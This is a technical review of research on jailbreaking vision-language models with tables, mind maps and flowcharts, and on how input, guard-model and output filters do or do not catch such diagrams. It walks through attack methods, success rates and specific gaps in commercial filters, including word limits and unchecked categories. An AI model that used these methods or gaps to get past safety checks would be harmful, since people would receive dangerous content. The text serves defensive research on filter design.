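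If classroom associations were the main cause, mind maps should also work better than tables, which are as common in offices as in schools. But GPT-4o completed 69.0% of the AdvBench-M requests in each format. A stricter test would put the same blanks into a layout with no classroom associations, such as an invoice.

*Anchoring the Mind of Multimodal Reasoners* offers a rival explanation, arguing that a model's safety judgement depends too heavily on whatever it sees first. Its attack presents a safe-looking mind map that sets up a line of reasoning, which then leads the model to justify a harmful request. The attack succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 82% on GPT-4o. If this explanation is right, a mind map could weaken refusals even with no blank to fill. However, the high success rates don't show that anchoring is the cause, since a model that was distracted by the mind map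 or treated it as teaching material might behave the same way.

### What the internal plot can show

Li and colleagues also plotted the internal vectors of two open models for plain requests and for the corresponding diagrams, and found that the two groups formed separate clusters. They concluded that the diagrams shift the model's internal state and so avoid activating its safety mechanisms.

Plain requests and completion tasks differ in wording, format and type of task, and any of these differences could be a simpler explanation for the clusters. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured how strongly the type of task shows up in the internal vectors of Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. They gave the model five kinds of task, including translation and sentiment analysis, and trained simple classifiers to identify the task from those vectors. The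 classifiers were 80% accurate at the first layer and 99% accurate by the sixth.

Maskey and colleagues also examined harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. In the middle layers, the vectors of these requests lay among those of answered requests for the same task. Clusters that reflect the task can therefore be of very little use in predicting whether the model will refuse. A plot of harmless garden maps and typed gardening questions would probably also show two clusters, although neither group has anything to do with safety mechanisms.

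A study needs harmless versions of both kinds of input to separate the effect of harm from the effect of the task. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) used such a design for typed jailbreaks in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They presented each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests both plainly and inside a jailbreak's wording, then computed a score for harmful intent from the model's internal attention. On Llama 3.1 8B, the jailbreak wording raised the share of harmful requests that produced harmful answers from 5% to 27%.

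Luo and colleagues evaluated the score using AUROC, which for harmful intent is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC fell from 0.936 for plain requests to 0.803 for disguised ones, so the disguise made harm harder to detect inside the model, but detection was still much better than guessing.

They also compared the disguised harmful requests that succeeded with those that failed. The successful ones tended to have lower harm scores, with an AUROC of 0.220, which means that a successful request scored higher than a failed one in only 22% of pairs. The same pattern appeared in other models and with other kinds of jailbreak. These results fit better with the model failing to detect the harm than with it detecting the harm and complying anyway, although a correlation can't prove this.

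The same comparison would help with diagrams. If the diagrams the model completed had lower harm scores than those it refused, that would support Li and colleagues' view that the model doesn't recognise the request. Their plot can't show this because it compares diagrams with plain requests and doesn't separate the diagrams that succeeded from those that failed.

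## Whether the picture or the structure does the work

A mind map breaks a request into a topic and headings, and it also turns the typed words into a picture. Comparing four versions of the school garden request would separate the effects of these two changes. The teacher could type "Write a watering plan for a school garden" or upload a picture of that sentence. The teacher could also type an outline with "School garden" at the top and nothing after the heading "Watering", or draw that outline as a mind map.

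If presenting a harmful request as a picture makes it more likely to succeed, pictured versions should succeed more often than typed ones. If the effect comes from structure, outlines should succeed more often than sentences, whether typed or pictured.

### A typed outline against a mind map

Li and colleagues tested all four forms on GPT-4o with 70 harmful requests, ten from each of seven categories. They used the *FigStep* method for the pictured sentence. The table shows how many requests succeeded.

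| | Plain request | Topic and headings |
|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0 | 38 |
| Pictured | 0 | 44 |

Splitting the typed request into headings raised the success rate from zero to 54%. Putting the plain request in a picture did not increase successes on this model, but drawing the outline as a mind map added six. A mind map with small random layout changes reached 48.

Six extra successes out of 70 is a gain of 62.9% − 54.3% = 8.6 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference tends to vary by chance, is

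√(0.543 × 0.457 / 70 + 0.629 × 0.371 / 70) ≈ 0.083,

or 8.3 points, if the two sets of results are independent. A difference of about one standard error is weak evidence, and researchers usually look for at least two. The data are compatible with anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 25.

Both conditions used the same requests, so the results were not really independent. A better test would count only the requests that succeeded in one form and failed in the other. Li and colleagues don't list these, but their category totals imply that at least nine requests succeeded only as mind maps and at least three only as typed outlines. Even if there were no others, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so this test can't show that the picture adds anything.

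The comparison between 48 and 38 is less clear. Chance would produce a gap that large between about 1% and 20% of the time, depending on which requests changed. All five layouts in the separate layout test also beat the typed outline, with 45 to 50 successes each, but these comparisons all use the same typed run, so they don't confirm the result independently. If that run scored low by chance, every layout would look better than it is.

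The typed outline was a fill-in template in JSON, a text format that pairs each label with a value, followed by a request to complete it. It kept the structure of the mind map, so the two are fairly comparable. But the request may have been worded differently from the one that accompanied the pictures, which could have raised or lowered the number of successes by a few.

Misreading may also hide an effect of the picture. On harmless questions with no separate image, Liu and colleagues found an average gap of 15.2% between typed and pictured versions across 18 models. A model might refuse mind maps less often than typed outlines but misread them more often, which would leave the success rates similar. Li and colleagues report only how often the typed outline succeeded, so their figures can't rule this out.

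*Checkup2Action* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a harmless task, where GPT-5.1 turned medical check-up reports into advice for patients. Its coverage of the issues in the reports was 0.08 lower with plain extracted text alone than with that text and the page images. Text that preserved the tables, section boundaries and reading order recovered 0.04 of that. This text also marked abnormal results, so not all of the recovery came from structure. Still, typed structure again accounted for part of the improvement, and the page images added more.

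### Plain requests in pictures

Other models answered a plain request in a picture more often than GPT-4o did. The next table gives Li and colleagues' success rates, in per cent, for the 350 SafeBench requests.

| Model | Plain request, typed | Plain request, pictured | Mind map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 6.3 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7 | 20.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 0.9 | 26.9 | 56.0 |
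| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.1 | 46.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.1 | 51.4 | 67.7 |
| InternVL3-9B | 16.3 | 54.0 | 74.6 |

On Gemini 2.0 Flash, moving the request into a picture accounted for most of the mind map's success. But the result depended heavily on the requests. On AdvBench-M, the same method succeeded 7.4% of the time on that model and 2.8% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while mind maps succeeded 69.9% and 88.4% of the time. SafeBench comes from the *FigStep* team, so its questions may suit that team's method. Li and colleagues don't report typed outlines for the other five models, so we can't tell from the gap between the last two columns whether those models needed a drawing or only the headings.

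More recent open models mostly refuse harmful requests written plainly in a picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten models 472 harmful requests. The models refused 79% to 99.6% of the requests when they were typed, and 62% to 100% when the words appeared in a picture with a neutral question asking for the steps of the activity shown. Eight models refused the pictures less often than the typed requests, five of them by less than five percentage points. The largest drop was from 79.2% to 61.7%, on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Gemma 4 31B refused the pictures more often.

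As a possible explanation, the same study identifies an average of 88 neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total, that contributed strongly to refusing typed requests. The researchers argue that reading harmful words in a picture activates the same safety mechanism, whereas a harmful scene without words often doesn't. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the requests written in images but only 57.8% of harmful images paired with the same neutral question. If this explanation is right, refusal training on text now carries over to words shown plainly in an image much better than it did when *FigStep* appeared.

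A picture can also make a disguised request less effective. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* and found that a riddle succeeded 13.8% of the time as a picture and 39.6% as text. A coded message showed the opposite pattern, succeeding 40.9% of the time as a picture and 10.7% as text.

### Flowcharts and the same steps as text

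The strongest evidence that the picture matters comes from *FC-Attack*, which trained a language model to break tasks into short steps, using 5,000 harmless examples from subjects such as cooking and gardening. The model then broke 50 harmful requests from AdvBench into steps. *FC-Attack* drew each set of steps as a vertical, a horizontal and an S-shaped flowchart, and showed the resulting 150 flowcharts to seven models in single-turn conversations. GPT-4o judged the answers.

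For comparison, they also typed the request, both alone and with its steps. The flowcharts contained the same request and steps. Success rates are in per cent, and the last column covers only the vertical flowchart.

| Model | Request typed | Request and steps typed | Flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2 | 36 | 76 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 6 | 16 | 76 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0 | 6 | 68 |
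| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Elsewhere the same paper gives 80% for Gemini and 88% for Qwen2-VL with vertical flowcharts, but the discrepancy is too small to change the comparison. The 40-point gap on Gemini is more than four standard errors, and the gap on Qwen2-VL is larger. On GPT-4o, the flowchart succeeded for only four of 50 requests, which could be chance.

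The picture alone may not explain these gaps, because the accompanying text probably differed too. *FC-Attack* calls the text sent with the flowcharts "benign", and that text names no harmful subject. But it gave the model a made-up reason to answer as fully as possible, and the system prompt told the model to disregard ethical limits. The paper doesn't report adding this text to the typed steps. If the researchers left it out, only the flowcharts came with persuasive text.

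*Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), a report by Ying, Wu and colleagues on the ATLAS Challenge 2025, gives some idea of how much persuasion can add. In the contest, 86 teams attacked multimodal models. The winning team tested its own flowcharts for 150 harmful requests on Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the models tested in *FC-Attack*. With a short typed prompt, 125 requests succeeded. When the team added further instructions to the prompt, all 150 did. On InternVL2-8B, the number rose from 126 to 148. These gains of 15 to 17 percentage points are much smaller than the gap between typed steps and flowcharts on Qwen2-VL. Persuasion therefore probably explains only part of that gap, although it might have had a larger effect on the typed steps, which had more room for improvement.

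### Reading the steps or writing them

The winning team also criticised *FC-Attack*, arguing that its flowcharts contained so much harmful content that they mainly exploited the model's ability to read text, instead of getting the model to produce harmful content itself. This is a fair concern about what counts as a success, because a model that copies out steps from a picture gives users little they didn't already have.

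The criticism doesn't explain the difference between text and picture, because the typed version contained the same steps. Qwen2-VL could have copied the typed steps too, but none of its answers to them counted as a success. *FC-Attack* also tested flowcharts cut down to a single step, which left much less to copy. The vertical single-step flowcharts still succeeded 70% of the time on Gemini 1.5 and 72% on Qwen2-VL. LLaVA-NeXT's rate fell from 76% to 42%, so the supplied steps mattered much more on that model.

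Another of the winning team's tests kept the content in a picture and changed only its arrangement, comparing a flowchart with a single box that held everything. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the flowchart succeeded for all 150 requests and the box for 138 (92%), a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tests. On InternVL2-8B, the flowchart succeeded for 148 and the box for 146. The separate boxes and arrows helped on one model, but both versions used the team's full persuasive prompt, which already succeeded so often with the single box that the arrangement could add little.

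The runner-up team's score rose from 75.54 to 85.27 when it added a flowchart, but Ying and colleagues don't describe the input that the flowchart replaced. In the second phase, highlighting one box in colour raised the team's score from 62.66 to 80.44. Colour doesn't change how the steps connect, so this gain came from the flowchart's appearance.

The font had a similar effect on some models. *FC-Attack* tried five decorative fonts in place of its standard one, and the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 4% to between 8% and 28%, depending on the font. A request counted as successful if any of its three flowcharts worked. GPT-4o's rate stayed at 30% or fell slightly. The words and arrows were the same in every font, so the rise on Claude is further evidence that appearance can matter apart from structure.

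Li and colleagues and *FC-Attack* may have reached different findings because their typed inputs differed. *FC-Attack* typed the forbidden request in full, which refusal training covers best, so moving it into a picture could make a large difference on models that handled pictured text poorly. Li and colleagues' outline had already removed the explicit request, so there was less for the picture to hide. GPT-4o fits this explanation, because it answered few of the flowcharts but more than half of the typed outlines. However, the two studies used different versions of GPT-4o and different requests, so this is only a plausible explanation.

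### The effect of attaching any image

Typed and drawn requests also differ in whether the model receives an image at all. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this difference by attaching a plain white picture to typed requests. They used 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky. They tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning mode both on and off, for a total of 22 model settings.

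To measure how readily a model refuses overall, they computed a threshold

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of harmful requests it refuses and F is the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A lower c means that the model refuses more. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of the harmful requests and 40.0% of the harmless ones, so c = −½ (1.29 − 0.25) = −0.52. With the blank image, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, and c fell to −1.25.

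The blank image clearly changed the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven more lenient. With reasoning off, MiMo-VL-7B-RL went from refusing 93.9% of harmful requests to refusing 69.6%. Even two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B changed in opposite directions, with the ordinary one becoming stricter and the reasoning one more lenient. An ordinary photograph had much the same effect as a blank image in most settings, while neutral text of the same length usually did not.

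Zhang and colleagues present this as a refutation of Li, Zhang and colleagues, who had concluded that refusal depends mainly on the typed request and not on the image. The results conflict less than the conclusions do. In the earlier study, eight of the ten models refused more than 90% of the typed harmful requests, which left little room for an image to raise the rate. Even so, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 85.6% to 95.6% when the researchers attached a blank image. Refusal rates for the harmless requests in the later study had more room to rise or fall.

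A fairer comparison for diagrams would attach a blank image to the typed outline. If the outline then succeeded as often as the mind map, any earlier difference would probably have come from the presence of an image. Neither Li and colleagues nor *FC-Attack* reports this control. The lack of this control matters more for some models than for others, and Zhang and colleagues tested no commercial models.

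*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain harmful requests to GPT-4o succeeded 1.3% of the time without an image and 0.0% with an unrelated photograph. An attack image raised the rate to 28.4%. The mere presence of an image evidently didn't make GPT-4o answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Adding an image might have more effect on a typed outline that already succeeds half the time, because many of its requests could be close to the point of refusal.

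### Which properties of a picture matter

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested which properties of an attack image make it effective. They used 313 harmful requests, four existing types of attack and five models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. In each comparison, they changed the image but kept the harmful wording the same. They attributed a difference in results to one property only if none of the other properties they measured had changed.

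Many of the tests used a grid of twelve tiles, three with parts of the request as text and nine with pictures. In one test, the researchers generated pictures to match each request, then swapped them so that every request had pictures made for a different one. This lowered the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by 12 percentage points. When they swapped pictures only between requests in the same category of harm, the rate fell by 9 points. The other four models showed no clear effect.

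This was the only difference that Chen and colleagues could attribute to a single property, but it has two possible explanations. Pictures related to the request may have made Qwen more likely to answer, or harmful pictures on another subject may have made it more likely to refuse. In an exploratory count, Qwen refused more often after the swap, which fits either explanation.

The number of different pictures had no detectable effect. With one, three or nine distinct pictures in the nine tiles, success rates on Gemma were 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%. On Qwen they rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These results don't support the idea that a busier image distracts a model from noticing harm, although the test could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

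In an earlier version of that test, success on Gemma rose from 2.9% with one tile to 45.7% with twelve. The researchers then found that only the twelve-tile version included the tiles with the request's words, so the increase could have come from including the request rather than from added complexity. A comparison of diagram layouts could have the same problem if a label were missing or illegible in one of them.

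The success rate also varied with how the images were prepared. The original attack on Gemma, which placed its pictures on white padding, succeeded 60% of the time, while a version that forced the pictures into squares succeeded 41% of the time. The test used only one answer per request and was not designed to isolate the effect of padding. But the 19-point gap is more than twice the 8.6-point difference between Li and colleagues' typed outline and their mind map, so small choices in how a picture is prepared could plausibly matter as much as the choice between text and picture.

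None of these images was a table, mind map or flowchart, and Chen and colleagues left out *FC-Attack* because it needs a trained generator. Their text-only control was the plain request rather than the same pieces typed out, so their results can't separate the effect of the picture from the effect of splitting the request. The relatedness result may not apply to mind maps, because the harmless headings in Li and colleagues' diagrams were always related to the topic, and no test used unrelated ones.

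## What safety filters see in a table or diagram

A diagram sent to a model may pass through several safety filters, each of which receives a different part of the request. The school garden map, sent with the words "Please complete the diagram", could go through the five checks below, although not every service uses all of them.

| Check | What it receives | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the typed prompt | "Please complete the diagram" | The whole picture |
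| Text extraction, then a text classifier | The labels as plain text | Lines, positions and the empty box |
| Guard model for images and text | The picture and the typed prompt | Fine detail, if the guard shrinks the picture |
| The model's own refusal training | The picture and the typed prompt | Fine detail, if the model shrinks the picture |
| Classifier on the output | The watering plan | The request that led to it |

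### Filters that take only text

A classifier that receives only the typed prompt can't detect a harmful diagram. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *0%, 45%, or 99%* with 100 plainly worded harmful requests. They sent each request as typed text, then as an image of the same words with a fixed prompt telling the model to answer the question in the image. Two text-only guard models, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B, blocked 100 and 81 of the typed requests, respectively, and none of the images. GuardReasoner-VL-7B, which also takes images, blocked 99 requests in each form.

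The text-only guards also let through all 200 harmless requests sent as pictures. The test software removed each picture before calling the guards, so they checked the same fixed prompt every time.

The amount of harm depends on the model behind the guard. With no guard, Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to 6% of the pictures and Pixtral 12B to 60%. Pixtral's rate was 59% with one text-only guard and 61% with the other, but GuardReasoner-VL cut it to 2%.

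A high refusal count can hide the fact that a guard blocked nothing. When InternVL3-8B ran with a text-only guard, 91 of the 100 pictured requests were refused, but all 91 refusals came from the model itself. With GuardReasoner-VL, all 100 were refused, 99 of them by the guard. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish the guard's refusals from the model's because a guard replaces the model's answer with a fixed message that they knew in advance.

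People who test a commercial service from outside often can't tell which check stopped a request. When Chen and colleagues filled nine tiles of their twelve-tile images with random noise, the attack had a 0% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the logs, all 313 requests had ended in an empty reply or an error from the provider's interface, so the result doesn't measure how often the model itself refuses. With ordinary photographs in those tiles, only 4.2% of requests ended that way. The logs don't include the reason the provider's system stopped them.

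The result for text-only guards also applies to tables and mind maps, since these guards don't receive images. GuardReasoner-VL's 99% may not apply to them, because the pictures in that test contained a complete harmful sentence and many diagrams don't.

### How text extraction flattens a layout

A text-only filter can check the words in an image once software has extracted them. Microsoft describes organisations that run the extracted words through a moderation system before sending the image to a model. In the simplest version, the software joins the words into a single string, which can lose the relations between them. The recipe table below has one blank cell.

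| Ingredient | Amount | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Flour | 300 | grams |
| Sugar | 200 | grams |
| Milk | | millilitres |

Software that reads along the rows returns "Ingredient Amount Unit Flour 300 grams Sugar 200 grams Milk millilitres". A careful reader could still work out that the milk has no amount. Software that reads down the columns returns "Ingredient Flour Sugar Milk Amount 300 200 Unit grams grams millilitres". This string has three ingredients and two amounts, but doesn't show which ingredient is missing one. Neither string marks the blank cell, even though the whole request is to fill it in.

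Radial diagrams fare worse. Suppose the teacher redraws the garden map with "School garden" in the middle, "Beds" above it, "Tools" to the right, "Compost" below and "Watering" to the left. An outer ring holds the notes: "six raised" above "Beds", "two spades, one rake" to the right of "Tools" and "two bins" below "Compost". The outer sector beside "Watering" is empty. Reading from top to bottom and from left to right gives five lines:

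- six raised
- Beds
- Watering School garden Tools two spades, one rake
- Compost
- two bins

The note about beds now comes before its heading and the note about compost comes after its own, so no simple rule matches notes to headings. "Watering" is now the first word of a line that is mostly about tools.

Software that extracts text can also change the order of steps. In an S-shaped flowchart, the first row runs from left to right and the second from right to left. If the steps in a chart about growing beans are "dig, sow, water" in the first row and "label, thin, pick" in the second, software that reads every row from left to right returns "dig, sow, water, pick, thin, label".

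Flattening a diagram into text does little to hide a request that is written out in full. The mind maps in *Mind Mapping Prompt Injection* included the forbidden request as a heading, and the flowcharts in *FC-Attack* also contained the full request. A filter on the extracted text would have had a fair chance of catching both. It would be less likely to catch the requests in Li and colleagues' diagrams, where the meaning depends on how the labels relate.

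Better extraction software would preserve more of a table's structure. Some models can already convert a picture of a table into code that records its rows and columns, including the empty cells. A filter that received this code would still have to identify an empty cell as a question, and it would need the typed prompt to determine that the user wanted an answer.

Extraction can also miss the words entirely. Chen and colleagues ran Tesseract, the older extraction program, on the text tiles from 20 of their images. It got 11.5% of the characters wrong at full size and 16.2% wrong after they shrank the images to the size that Gemma 3 4B receives, which would leave most requests readable. But in a separate check, Tesseract found at least one expected word in only 8.3% of the twelve-tile images. Gemma evidently read the words much more often, because the attack often succeeded with the text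 tiles and rarely without them.

### Single labels and whole requests

A filter may also go wrong by judging each label separately. Suppose a school kitchen doesn't serve nuts to Class 3 because one child has a nut allergy. The labels "Class 3" and "Walnut cake" are each harmless, but a menu that puts the cake in the Class 3 row breaks the rule.

If h is a filter's score for how harmful something is, a filter that checks labels separately computes

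max [h(Class 3), h(Walnut cake)],

while the rule concerns h(Class 3, Walnut cake). No threshold on the first quantity can stand in for the second. A threshold strict enough to stop this menu would also ban walnut cake for every other class.

A classifier that takes all the labels at once can avoid this problem only if the extracted text shows which labels belong together. When the menu lists six classes and six cakes, a flattened list contains both "Class 3" and "Walnut cake" whether or not the kitchen has broken its rule.

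Li and colleagues chose headings that look harmless by themselves so that their diagrams would get past filters on extracted text. They didn't test the diagrams against such a filter, and their one defence test used a warning prompt. They also suggest that *FigStep* now fails on some advanced models because those models have built-in filters of this kind, but better refusal training would explain the failures equally well.

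Some mind maps that carry hidden instructions openly name a dangerous subject as their topic, and a filter that blocks sensitive words would catch those. It would also catch a history teacher's mind map about the same subject. The two differ in the information needed to fill in their blank branches.

*Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) proposes FlowGuard, a detector that checks how the image and the typed prompt combine. It compares the answers a model would predict from the text alone, from the image alone and from both together. The two sources should support each other in ordinary use, so FlowGuard treats an unusual divergence as a sign of attack.

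FlowGuard might produce a large divergence even for a harmless completion task. "Please complete the diagram" gives no hint of watering, and the garden map alone contains no request. The method would need testing on ordinary tables and mind maps before anyone could rely on it for harmful ones.

### Guard models that take images

A guard model that takes both the picture and the typed prompt has all the information it needs to judge a diagram, but such a guard helped little in the one direct test on flowcharts. *FC-Attack* reported an average attack success rate of 58.6% across seven models with no defence, and 51.7% with Llama Guard 3 Vision checking the inputs. The largest reduction was on LLaVA-NeXT, from 92% to 78%.

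These figures may understate how many flowcharts the guard blocked. Each request had three flowcharts and counted as a success if any one of them worked. The guard removed about 12% of the successes (6.9 / 58.6). When all three flowcharts worked, the guard had to block all three to remove the success. If it judged each flowchart independently, blocking 49% of them would be enough to produce the 12% reduction, since 0.49³ ≈ 0.12. But the three flowcharts contained the same words, so the decisions were probably far from independent and the true rate lower.

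JailGuard, a detector that makes altered copies of an input, reduced the average to 51.4%. It runs the copies through MiniGPT-4 and checks whether the responses disagree. A flowchart with legible text may well get similar responses after small alterations, which would leave JailGuard little to detect.

*FC-Attack* suggests that both detectors judge visual content better than text in images. Later results in *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) count against this explanation for Llama Guard 3 Vision. The model scored zero on each of two image sets where the task was to judge the image itself, but 96.2 out of 100 on harmful typed prompts from the HarmBench dataset. It seems to be mainly a text classifier that gets little information from images.

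Wang and colleagues compared ten existing multimodal guards with three of their own. The next table gives some of the guards' average F1 scores, out of 100, for detecting unsafe content.

| Guard model | Inputs with images | Responses to images | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 80.6 | 77.7 | 83.7 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 78.3 | 69.0 | 78.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 78.0 | 62.8 | 80.6 |
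| ProGuard-7B | 75.0 | 72.1 | 79.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 68.2 | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.3 | 51.9 | 74.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 25.2 | 37.3 | 71.7 |

The best guards are now far better than the one in the flowchart test. Over all seven tasks with images, SafeAtlas Guard-8B averaged 79.7, compared with 28.7 for Llama Guard 3 Vision. SafeAtlas Guard's lead of about four points over its closest rival is less certain, because Wang and colleagues set the cut-off for its continuous risk score using each test's own validation data where they could. Rivals that give only a yes-or-no verdict had no such adjustment.

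None of this measures performance on structured images. Wang and colleagues don't describe any of their test sets as containing tables or diagrams. They trained their guards on images from the web and from image generators, choosing those that matched written descriptions of risky scenes. An unfinished mind map would rarely match such a description.

The training labels could also carry over older guards' mistakes. Wang and colleagues labelled requests by combining the verdicts of Qwen3Guard, which takes only text, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4. They report that the three often disagreed, and they used the disagreement to mark borderline cases. But if all three miss a harmful request in a diagram, the label will be "safe", and training will teach the new guard to miss it too. People checked 4,500 items and found 94.3% correct, but that check covered the same kinds of image.

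A guard may also be worse at following a diagram than the model it protects. SafeAtlas Guard-8B is a further-trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B, which often misjudged arrows in Yoshida and colleagues' diagrams. If the guard has the same weakness, it could attach a heading to the wrong topic and pass a harmful request that a stronger model then reads correctly.

Other recent guards might do better. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for text, images, video and audio that was trained on 181,000 examples and reasons before giving a verdict. Reasoning could help a guard put a split request back together, but this would need to be tested on diagrams. Text-only guards also remain in use. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate audio and video, gave Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B and YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B only the text, even when a task included an image,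 while Nemotron 3.5, SingGuard-4B and Shieldstral-1.0-3B received both. The 2025 flowchart experiment still appears to be the most direct evidence on how guards handle structured images.

Any new test would have to give the filter the diagram and not the request behind it, because a deployed filter never receives the original wording. Zhang and colleagues compared the two conditions using typed requests disguised as code or formal logic. The filter WildGuard blocked 28 to 30% of the requests in disguised form and 98% when the evaluation gave it the original wording.

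### Screening by file size or pixel values

A filter could ignore the words and look for images with unusual statistics, which would be fast and take little compute. Chen and colleagues tried two such measures on individual tiles from their attack images: the tile's size as a compressed JPEG file and its entropy, which is low when most pixels have the same few values and high when the values vary widely. They compared the tiles with web images of the same dimensions, including photographs, fliers, party invitations and a meme.

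Neither file size nor entropy separated attack tiles from ordinary ones well. File size had an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing. A filter based on it that caught 80% of attack tiles would also flag 67% of ordinary ones. Entropy did worse than guessing, at 0.42, because the attack tiles included plain text on a simple background. Combining the two measures raised the AUROC slightly, to 0.68, but a filter that caught 80% of attack tiles this way also flagged 76% of ordinary ones.

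These tiles came from photo composites. Images of words on a plain background, such as tables and diagrams, have very low entropy. The *FigStep* images in the same study averaged 0.9 bits per pixel, compared with 6.4 for composites with ordinary photographs. An entropy screen could therefore probably tell diagrams from photographs, but it would have trouble telling a harmful table from a recipe table because their entropy would be similar.

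### What commercial filters check

Providers' own documents describe large gaps in how their filters handle text in images. OpenAI's moderation guide says the company's current moderation model scores images for violence, self-harm and sexual content. The model scores only text for hate, harassment and "illicit" content, which includes advice on committing illegal acts. An image sent without text gets a score of zero in those categories. If a user sends a diagram with the text "Please complete the diagram", the model scores only those four words for illicit content.

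Amazon's cloud service checks words in images, but according to AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters*, it evaluates only the first 100. The garden map has far fewer, but a planting calendar with 30 rows of four words has 120, so the last five rows would go unchecked. Customers have to switch image checking on. It covers misconduct and prompt attacks in four regions, but regions with a preview version check images only for hate, insults, sexual content and violence. AWS's sample configuration applies the misconduct and prompt-attack filters only to text.

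Microsoft offers a service that analyses an image, the words inside it and the accompanying text together, which is closer to judging the whole request. Customers can turn text extraction on or off, and the service reads at most 1,000 characters from an image and drops the rest. The service covers only hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so a request for help with fraud falls outside its categories even if it reads every word.

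Google Cloud's filtering service, Model Armor, checks different types of content depending on how a customer connects to it. The direct programming interface handles text, documents and images. Most integrations with other Google Cloud services check only text. The integration with Gemini Enterprise also accepts documents, but Google Cloud says it doesn't screen images embedded in them. Model Armor would therefore check a mind map uploaded as an image through the direct interface, but not the same mind map pasted into a report and uploaded to Gemini Enterprise.

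These documents describe what input the filters accept, but none gives a detection rate for tables or diagrams. Companies may run internal checks that they don't describe. Still, a customer who turns on a provider's "image" filter can't assume that it reads the whole picture or covers every kind of harm.

### Checking the answer

An output check avoids most of these difficulties because it examines what the model wrote. The watering plan comes out in ordinary words whether the teacher types the request or draws it as a mind map or radial diagram, so the filter doesn't have to find the blank branch, follow lines or work out what the user meant.

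Llama Guard 3 8B blocked none of the pictured requests when Zhang and colleagues tested it as an input filter. Li and colleagues used the same model to judge their attacks, counting an attack as successful only when the model classified the answer as unsafe. An output filter running this model with the same settings would therefore have blocked every success they reported, in every layout. It may still have missed some harmful answers that the reported rates don't include, because the model's classifications sometimes differed from human labels.

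OpenAI's interface can return moderation scores for the input and the generated answer together. The illicit category applies to the answer because it is text, even if the request was in a picture. The model generates its answer as usual, so the application has to check the scores before showing it. The scores arrive only when the answer is complete, so an application that displays the answer as the model writes it can't check them first. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content, and advises against blocking automatically based on a score.

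Output checks depend on the answer making sense by itself. If the model returns the whole garden map with a completed "Watering" branch, the filter receives the topic, the heading and the plan. If it returns only the missing entry, such as "twice a week, before nine", the filter receives a phrase with no indication of what it refers to. Giving the filter the diagram as well would restore the context, but the filter would then have to read the diagram correctly.

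### How rare attacks affect the value of an alert

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service receives a million diagrams and 100 of them are malicious. A filter catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones:

- true alerts: 0.90 × 100 = 90
- false alerts: 0.02 × 999,900 = 19,998
- all alerts: 90 + 19,998 = 20,088

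Only about 0.45% of the alerts are true, or one in 223. In general, if p is the share of inputs that are malicious, t the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of harmless inputs that it flags, the share of alerts that are true is

pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

When attacks are very rare, the false-alarm rate affects the share of alerts that are true far more than the catch rate does. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add only ten true alerts, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove 9,999 false ones.

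A false-alarm rate of 2% is plausible for current guards. Zhang and colleagues' results on typed text imply that Llama Guard 3 8B wrongly blocked one of 100 ordinary harmless prompts and WildGuard blocked 13. On harmless prompts chosen because they resemble harmful ones, the figures were 10 and 78. At WildGuard's rate for ordinary prompts, a million diagrams would produce about 130,000 alerts. At the JPEG screen's 67% false-alarm rate, they would produce about 670,000 alerts, 80 of them correct.

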